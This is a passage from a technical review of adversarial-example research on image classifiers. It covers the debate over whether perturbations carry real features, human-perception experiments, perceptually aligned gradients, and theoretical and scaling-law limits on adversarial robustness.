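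With more letters in the training data, attacks confined to the manifold succeeded less often, in line with the falling error rate on ordinary test images, but unrestricted attacks worked about as well as before. This difference is stronger evidence than the right angles that the boundary's position is a separate cause, since chance alone could produce the right angles. It also fits the artificial visual task of Kindermans and Staats, in which most adversarial errors lay off the manifold. The geometric view better explains the errors on the manifold, which become rarer as test error falls.

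It is still unclear whether networks are unusually steep off the manifold, because Shamir's comparison of attacks confined to the manifold with unrestricted attacks used autoencoders to estimate where the manifold lies. Repeating the comparison on realistic images rendered from known settings would remove that uncertainty. If the confined attacks needed larger perturbations than expected by chance, the result would support the dimpled-manifold model. If they needed smaller ones, the network would be most sensitive to the ways real images differ.

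## Whether the perturbations carry meaning

A perturbation that makes a network label a dog as a cat may add faint patterns that real cats have, or it may exploit a fault in that one network that has nothing to do with cats. We can't tell which from the position of the decision boundary. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that standard attacks add real patterns, because networks trained on perturbed images, labelled with the class the attack aimed for, could classify ordinary photographs. Researchers have since tested this claim with specially built attacks, other learning methods and human viewers.

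### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, described the dispute as a choice between two worlds. In World 1, perturbations exploit directions that a network is sensitive to but that don't help it classify new images, so better training might remove the problem. In World 2, perturbations reverse patterns that help the network classify new images.

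Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that both kinds of perturbation exist. An ordinary targeted attack lowers the attacked network's loss for the target class t. Nakkiran's attack lowers

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x + δ, y)

where f is the attacked network, y is the true class and the f_i are ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. The first term pushes f towards "cat", while the average keeps the other ten networks on "dog". A cat pattern that all the networks recognise would raise the average, so the attack has to rely on sensitivities peculiar to f.

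Nakkiran tested these perturbations on a newly trained CIFAR-10 network, then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels (aeroplanes labelled as cars, and so on). The last two columns show how the retrained networks classified ordinary test images.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained network gives the true class | Retrained network gives the shifted label |
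|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the network they were made for, but almost never fooled a new one. A new network trained on the perturbed images, with the target class as the label, learned nothing about that class. It learned the rule that a person would see in the training set, and so labelled aeroplanes as cars.

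These perturbations may still contain features of the true class. The attack optimises an average over the ten networks that improves when they become more confident in the true class, so it can add faint dog patterns to a picture of a dog. These patterns would help a new network link dogs with the shifted label, which may partly explain why 75.9% is so much higher than 40.4%. But the experiment shows that a perturbation can fool a network without containing any learnable trace of the target class.

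Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each image is all black (−1) or all white (+1) with slight noise on each pixel, and one image in ten has the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. Tanay and Griffin had produced the same kind of overfitting in a linear classifier.

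Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results but replied that they had never meant to trace every adversarial example to useful features. Their argument requires only that some adversarial perturbations come from such features, because then repairing a network's faults won't be enough to make it robust. They also drew support from Nakkiran's table. Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations don't learn to classify ordinary images, and the perturbations don't fool other networks. This fits the link that Ilyas's team had found, across five network designs, between how well a design learns from perturbations and how readily they transfer to it.

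Other commenters asked whether something simpler could explain the relabelling result. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much of the result robust features could account for. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness follows from a formula, and trained a new linear classifier on those alone. This classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images when the targets were random, but only 6.8% when the labels were shifted, which is worse than guessing. Nonlinear features might account for more. Still, the figures are close to those from the original team's own check with a robust network, and they do not undermine the shifted-label result.

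Eric Wallace suggested that the new network copies the attacked one, which is called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that a network of a different design can't copy the weights. It can copy the features, but it would then do badly on new images if those features didn't help classify them. This seems right, and it makes distillation more a description of the result than a competing explanation.

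### Other ways of learning

All these experiments trained networks with labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a real feature should also be useful to a network that learns in another way, so they tried three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in. The third method trains a diffusion model.

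They filtered the training images through a robust or an ordinary network, as Ilyas's team had done, and used each method to train new networks on the filtered images. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features each new network had learned, and divided its test accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with unfiltered images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio for any method, including training with labels, was 0.791 for images filtered by the robust network and 0.307 for images filtered by the ordinary one. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, images filtered by the ordinary network gave a ratio of 0.645 with labels but 0.141 with a diffusion model.

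Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker puts on training images so that a network learns to rely on it. The comparison is weak in one respect, because non-robust features help a network classify unmodified test images, while the attacker's mark can't help with ordinary photographs that don't contain it.

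Learning without labels would also miss these features even if they predict the class well. Images filtered by an ordinary network look mostly like the randomly chosen pictures from which the filtering started, which are unrelated to the label. A network trained to fill in hidden patches reduces its loss most by learning what is plainly visible, and faint patterns hardly affect that loss. The low ratios therefore show that some methods don't pick up the faint patterns, not that the patterns carry no information about the class.

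The transfer results are harder to explain with Ilyas's account. Adversarial examples made on one network trained with labels fooled networks of other designs trained with labels, but they transferred poorly to a network trained by contrastive learning, even one with the same ResNet-50 design. If the features belonged to the images alone, the training method shouldn't matter so much. The patterns a network relies on evidently depend heavily on its training objective.

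Li's team also questioned whether training on robust images produces robust networks. They measured 18.9% robust accuracy when they trained with labels and attacked the network using AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, about three points below the figure from Ilyas's team. But robust accuracy was only 0.23% with contrastive learning and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

### Tests on people

If perturbations contain real patterns of the target class, people might respond to them slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 participants in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, and added a stage before each network that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a burst of masking patterns, and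 chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of the 255 steps. As a control, the team added the same perturbation upside down, which left networks almost unaffected. Participants made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reported a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points for a test with the same design and number of participants.

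People might make more mistakes simply because the perturbation hid something important. To test this, Elsayed's team also ran trials in which both answer choices were wrong. For example, they perturbed an image of an aeroplane towards "dog" by up to 40 steps and offered "cat" and "dog" as the choices. Participants picked the attacker's class significantly more often than the 50% expected by chance in all three groups of classes. But these perturbations are visible, at eight to ten times the usual ImageNet budget, and people with unlimited time generally still saw the original object.

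Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and cut the perturbations to between 2 and 16 steps. In their best-controlled experiment, 389 participants saw two copies of one picture side by side, one perturbed towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they picked the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like. Because the pair stays the same while the question changes, a general preference for the sharper or cleaner copy can't produce the effect.

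Participants chose the answer the attack favoured slightly more often than chance, by 5 to 7 percentage points on average over the four perturbation sizes. At 2 steps, they chose it on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Two further experiments found average biases of 3 to 5 points (389 participants) and 5 to 7 points (396 participants).

This is good evidence that some perturbations contain something that people connect with the target class, but it's less clear that this is a non-robust feature. A perturbation can also carry a weak trace of robust features, as in Goh's test with random targets, and a viewer who has to choose between two nearly identical pictures may notice it. Perturbations made on self-attention networks contain more edges than those made on convolutional ones, and participants preferred them, so faint outlines probably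 play a part. The results may not hold for perturbations made against a single network, because an attack on many networks at once favours whatever the networks share, while Nakkiran's attack suppresses it.

Forced-choice tests can also overstate how closely human perception matches a network's. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate a network's label for adversarial images, most of them conspicuous ones such as patterned static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, traced much of that agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour. When they controlled for which images and answer options were used, agreement fell to near chance.

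Perturbations affect people far more when they are made on robust networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 online participants each picture for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. They made the perturbations on ResNet-50 networks with an ℓ2 budget of up to 30. Random noise of that size doesn't disturb human perception. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

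A budget of 30 is large by the standards of most robustness research. On a 224×224 colour image it allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 of the 255 steps, five times the length of the largest perturbation under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. At that size, it is unclear whether the attack fools people or changes what the picture shows. If most viewers call the result a dog, then "dog" would also be its label under a scheme based on human judgement. The experiment shows that robust networks' perturbations carry meaning, but if anything it suggests that ordinary networks' perturbations do not.

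### Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found the same contrast in the input gradients. An ordinary network's gradient looks like noise when displayed as an image, while an adversarially trained network's gradient traces the object's outlines. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found a similar effect in networks made robust by randomized smoothing, so it isn't specific to adversarial training.

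*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses the image manifold to explain why some models' gradients look meaningful to people. Let g be the gradient of a class score and g_off its component at right angles to the manifold. Small Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ changes the score by a mean square of about σ²‖g‖², or σ²‖g_off‖² if the noise is confined to off-manifold directions. The ratio of the second to the first, ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖², is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If off-manifold noise does not change a network's score, its gradient must therefore point along the manifold, towards other plausible images.

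Robust training produces such networks because a network can become less sensitive off the manifold without losing accuracy on photographs. A penalty on ‖g‖² is the sum of penalties on ‖g_on‖² and ‖g_off‖². Photographs don't vary off the manifold, so reducing g_off doesn't affect accuracy on them, whereas reducing g_on weakens the network's response to real differences between classes. Srinivas and colleagues call this an argument, not a proof.

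Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit it. With little or no robust training, networks reacted more to random changes off the manifold than to equally large ones along it. This also supports the dimpled manifold model, although the team had to estimate the manifold with autoencoders, as Shamir's team did. As robust training got stronger, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, and the gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model trained to generate images. When the team increased robustness further, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, accuracy dropped sharply and the gradients became less recognisable.

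A robust network's recognisable gradient shows what the network relies on, but an ordinary network's noisy gradient can also carry meaning. In a model problem from Tsipras and colleagues, one input value matches the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many others have only a slight tendency towards the label's sign. If there are 3,072 of these weak values, each with a mean of 0.054 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. The gradient of a classifier that uses this average is spread evenly over all 3,072 values and would have no recognisable pattern, yet every entry reflects real information about the label. An attacker who can shift each value by 0.108 can make them all tend towards the wrong sign. Adversarial training makes the classifier use the single reliable value instead, which lowers its accuracy to 95% and gives it a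 gradient that a person could interpret.

Training a network to have recognisable gradients can also make it more robust. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this finding to *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022).

### Robust networks still don't see what people see

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers divide images into classes much as people do. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed, so that one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels without a time limit, with ten judgements per picture.

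Each classifier agreed with the participants on 48.6% to 51.3% of the trials with pictures made to target it, whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' figures are near chance partly because the two classifiers always give opposite answers. A participant who agrees with one must disagree with the other, so the average over all four has to be about 50%. The experiment could still have found that people consistently agreed with one classifier, but it didn't.

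This constraint doesn't apply to the 17 other robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers didn't agree with participants detectably more often.

These pictures are not small perturbations of photographs, so the study doesn't contradict Gaziv's. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's decision boundaries only within a small distance of its training images. Similarly, when Salvatore's team started from noise, even a very robust network produced recognisable pictures for only a few classes.

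### What is still in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Ilyas's group grants that overfitting and high dimension can cause adversarial examples, that their definition of a non-robust feature is too broad, and that some features may be learnable only by certain network designs. Nakkiran grants that standard PGD finds real features. Li's team agrees that non-robust features work well for classification with labels and denies only that this is enough to make them real, so the disagreement is partly about what "real" means. The researchers who tested people accept that small perturbations affect human viewers far less than they affect networks.

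Nobody has established how much of an ordinary network's fragility comes from useful patterns and how much from faults in the network. Researchers could settle this with images rendered from known settings, if the task were simple enough for them to calculate the most accurate possible classifier. They could train an ordinary network on an unlimited supply of such images and compare its margin with that of the ideal classifier. If the margins were about the same, the fragility would come from the data, and any classifier that used all the available information would share it. If the ideal classifier withstood much larger perturbations, most of the fragility would come from the network.

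A study could repeat Veerabadran's side-by-side test on people with Nakkiran's perturbations instead of the usual ones, to separate the part of a perturbation that networks share from the part specific to one network. If people's slight bias towards the target class disappeared, they must have been responding to patterns that networks share. If it survived, even perturbations from which a new network learns nothing about the target class would contain something people can see.

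## Whether data, scale and training can remove the vulnerability

If the fragility comes from faults in networks, better training should be able to remove it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why nobody has managed this. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Later work added a fifth possibility, that the networks are too small.

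### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on their toy problem, in which one input value matches the label 95% of the time and thousands of others are only weakly correlated with it. A classifier's robust accuracy on this problem is at most 19 times its error rate on unmodified inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy on unmodified inputs can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

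The proof relies on the 5% of inputs whose reliable value is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four-fifths of these right, which it can do only by following the weak values instead of the reliable one. An attacker can reverse the weak values of an ordinary input so that it looks just like one of these cases from the other class. The classifier then follows the weak values again and misclassifies the input.

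More data doesn't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution exactly, but the training objective matters. Tsipras's team proved that a standard linear classifier trained on unlimited data gets over 99% of unmodified inputs right but under 1% of attacked ones. The same classifier trained on the worst-case loss gets 95% of both right.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real classes don't overlap in this way. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or 54 of the 255 steps, which is nearly seven times the usual budget of 8. The distance is also about seven times the usual budget on MNIST, and about three times on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, once a few duplicate or very noisy images are removed.

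They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever classes are separated in this way. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the class of the nearest image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

This classifier needs every possible image of each class, but a real one has only the training set. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that even when classes are well separated, an image can be closer to a sample from another class than to any sample from its own. The ℓ∞ distance also makes images look well separated, because it depends only on the largest of 3,072 differences. Even two photographs of the same kind of object are usually far apart by this measure. The measurement is good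 evidence that the classes in these datasets don't overlap, but it doesn't show how hard a robust boundary is to learn.

A more recent theorem, from Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, covers classes that overlap. It compares the most accurate possible classifier with the one that does best under attack, when the classifier can have any shape. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, the robust boundary lies within a multiple of ε of it, and if it has corners, within a multiple of √ε. So a small budget need not reduce accuracy much. This doesn't contradict Tsipras's result, where the budget is large enough to reverse most of the useful information.

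But the theorem guarantees little for images. In the smooth case, the multiple grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, dε is about 96, far larger than the pixel range of 0 to 1. The version for finite training sets requires more than ε^(−1.5d) samples, which here is over 10^6,900. These are sufficient conditions, and real training may need far less.

In practice, robust networks are still less accurate on unmodified images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design, and found an average accuracy loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Only two of the 184 matched models beat their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points. The gap is smaller for the ten most robust models on CIFAR-10, which average 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier.

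The trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness can differ between models. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mixture of unmodified images and images attacked at several perturbation budgets. With a larger share of unmodified images, a WideResNet-28-10 gained 0.4 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.6 points of accuracy under attack at 8/255. The same change improved both measures for a smaller ResNet-18.

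### How much data robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a problem in which a robust classifier exists but takes many training examples to learn. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with means θ and −θ, where θ has length √d. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to about d^(1/4).

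One labelled example, multiplied by its label, gives the weights of an accurate classifier. Averaging about ε²√d such products makes the classifier robust to an ℓ∞ budget ε. Provably, no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the robust error is close to one half. For a fixed budget, robust learning therefore needs √d times as much data, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

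A worked case shows why robustness needs more data. Let d = 3,072, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 4. The weights learned from one example are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels on new examples, and the classifier gets about 0.05% of them wrong. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by shifting each value by 0.3 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.3‖w‖₁, a sum that every noisy weight increases. The average score falls to about zero, and the classifier gets about half the examples wrong. Averaging five examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to bring the robust error below 0.1%.

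The proof of the lower bound uses a single perturbation for each class that works against every learning algorithm. In this model, perturbations therefore transfer between classifiers simply because the classifiers all learned from the same limited data.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt's team also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only one example. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits a network needed to become robust. The same change made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

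Adversarially trained networks behave as if they had too little training data. Schmidt's network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. Yang and colleagues measured a similar gap, with accuracy of about 93% on attacked training images and 43.5% on attacked test images. When they added dropout, which switches off random neurons during training to limit overfitting, a TRADES network improved from 48.6% to 52.3%. Later gains from extra and synthetic images also suggest a shortage of data.

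Data may not be the fundamental obstacle. Bubeck and colleagues note that a factor of √d is modest. They proved that for a broad range of problems, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time to search can identify it from relatively few examples.

### How much computation it needs

For their main result, they built a problem in which a simple linear classifier is accurate but fragile. A robust classifier also exists, but it must use a few hidden directions along which the classes are far apart. The data along these directions match ordinary Gaussian noise in their averages, variances and many higher moments, so simple statistics don't reveal the directions. A learner that works from statistics of the data, as gradient descent does, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d to find them.

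Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) strengthened this result in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. They describe a classification problem where a robust classifier can withstand perturbations about as large as the inputs, but any efficient learner that found it would break a standard cryptographic assumption.

So robust learning can be intractable even when ordinary learning is easy. This may not be true for photographs. The hidden directions were chosen to defeat a learner, but nothing suggests that the difference between a cat and a dog is hidden in this way, and people seem to learn it without much trouble.

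### How many parameters it needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask how large a network must be to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio anywhere between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. A function with p parameters that fits n noisy labels in d dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

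√(nd/p)

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the noise. About n parameters are enough to fit the labels at all, but a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

The argument rests on concentration of measure. When the dimension d is large, a function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant over most of the data, so it can't be near +1 on many points and near −1 on many others. The probability that one particular function fits n random ±1 labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so for one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

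CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A model with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of at least about √3072 ≈ 55 to fit the data. If inputs have length 1 and labels are ±1, a perturbation of 1.8% of the input's length could change the output from 1 to 0. With 154 million parameters, the law no longer rules out a smooth fit.

The theorem makes three main assumptions:

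- The parameters aren't enormous, and the function changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs are spread out enough for concentration of measure to hold, or are a mixture of such distributions.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits the training set more closely than the noise should allow.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law can fail for three-layer networks if the first assumption is dropped and weights are unlimited. Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proved that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks even with unlimited weights, up to a logarithmic factor. Without the second assumption, the factor d disappears. Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) reports that the general bound proved in Wu, Huang and Zhang's *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) is only about √(n/p), which n parameters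 are enough to satisfy. Peter also showed that a weaker form of concentration preserves the original law, but only for networks whose complexity is at most about 61 times the number of training examples. The guarantee is weaker for larger networks.

The right values of n and d for real images are uncertain. If photographs vary in only about 20 directions, the requirement for CIFAR-10 falls from 154 million parameters to a million. If d is unchanged but the network also has to fit 50 million synthetic images, the requirement rises to 154 billion. Bubeck and Sellke give estimates for two other datasets, which they call highly speculative. For MNIST they predict 1 to 10 million parameters, but in Mądry's experiments robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion, so even Wang's billion-parameter network would be at least ten times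 too small.

Size alone wouldn't be enough, because the law gives only a necessary condition for robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one simple type of network stays fragile however many parameters it has, while another becomes robust at about the predicted size. A network with a large Lipschitz constant also isn't necessarily fragile on real images, because its steepest slope may be far from any of them.

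### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

In 2024, researchers measured how much data and size actually buy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. In their main version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones. With their second-best image generator, E was 0.56, and with hypothetical perfect images it would be 0.48.

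The fit implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. This result is more consistent with Schmidt's account than with the idea that networks are too small. Further scaling raised robust accuracy to 73.71%, which still leads the CIFAR-10 leaderboard.

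The same curve predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10^21 for the record model. Performing that many operations would take 25,000 of the best processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

Bartoldson's team then asked whether the ceiling came from the networks or from the test. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record model had misclassified. The team judged 727 of these images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, whether confidently or not. Assuming people would classify all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted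 ceiling.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks. The ceiling extrapolates a curve over nine orders of magnitude, for one family of networks and one training method. The human figure comes from three people who knew the project. They also made mistakes on the unmodified versions of these images, where their accuracy was only about 25 points higher, so some of the 10% error rate is ordinary human error. The attack was aimed at the network, so the 90% doesn't measure people's accuracy under attacks designed to fool them.

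The finding about invalid images is more solid. It means that a perturbation of 8/255 can sometimes change what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, so 100% is the wrong target. Without the invalid images, the record model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points. The finding also exposes a weakness in Yang's argument. The distance between photographs doesn't guarantee that a perturbation within the budget leaves the content unchanged, because an attacked horse can look like another animal without being close to any actual photograph of one.

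The leaderboard can't show whether the curve has held since, because its newest models date from 2024. A fair test would use ten or a hundred times the record model's computation and compare the result with the prediction.

### Large encoders trained without attacks

Ordinary training has grown much faster than adversarial training, partly because each adversarial step in Bartoldson's set-up takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. The largest ordinarily trained models are still fragile, which suggests that too little data is not the only cause.

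An early comparison of 18 ImageNet models, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. By its fitted formula for ℓ∞ perturbations, the perturbation needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is just over a third the size of that needed at 60%. The models differed in design as well as accuracy, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

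CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, hundreds of times as many as ImageNet has, and it is still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration of this by Stanislav Fort. They started their own measurements of CLIP's perceptual manifolds from noise, so their results don't show how robust CLIP is on photographs.

Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* applied untargeted PGD to the images given to LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 Vision (8 billion). Both became less accurate. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it, especially under larger perturbations.

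A smaller drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model. A model that falls from 50% to 30% loses less than one that falls from 80% to 40%, but ends up with fewer right answers. The models compared also differ in size, design and training data, so the result can't show the effect of scale alone. Measuring that effect would require training one encoder design on steadily larger sets of images, without attacks, and measuring the margin each time. Tsipras's toy problem suggests the margin would stay small, because even unlimited data leaves an ordinarily trained classifier in that problem relying on the weak values.
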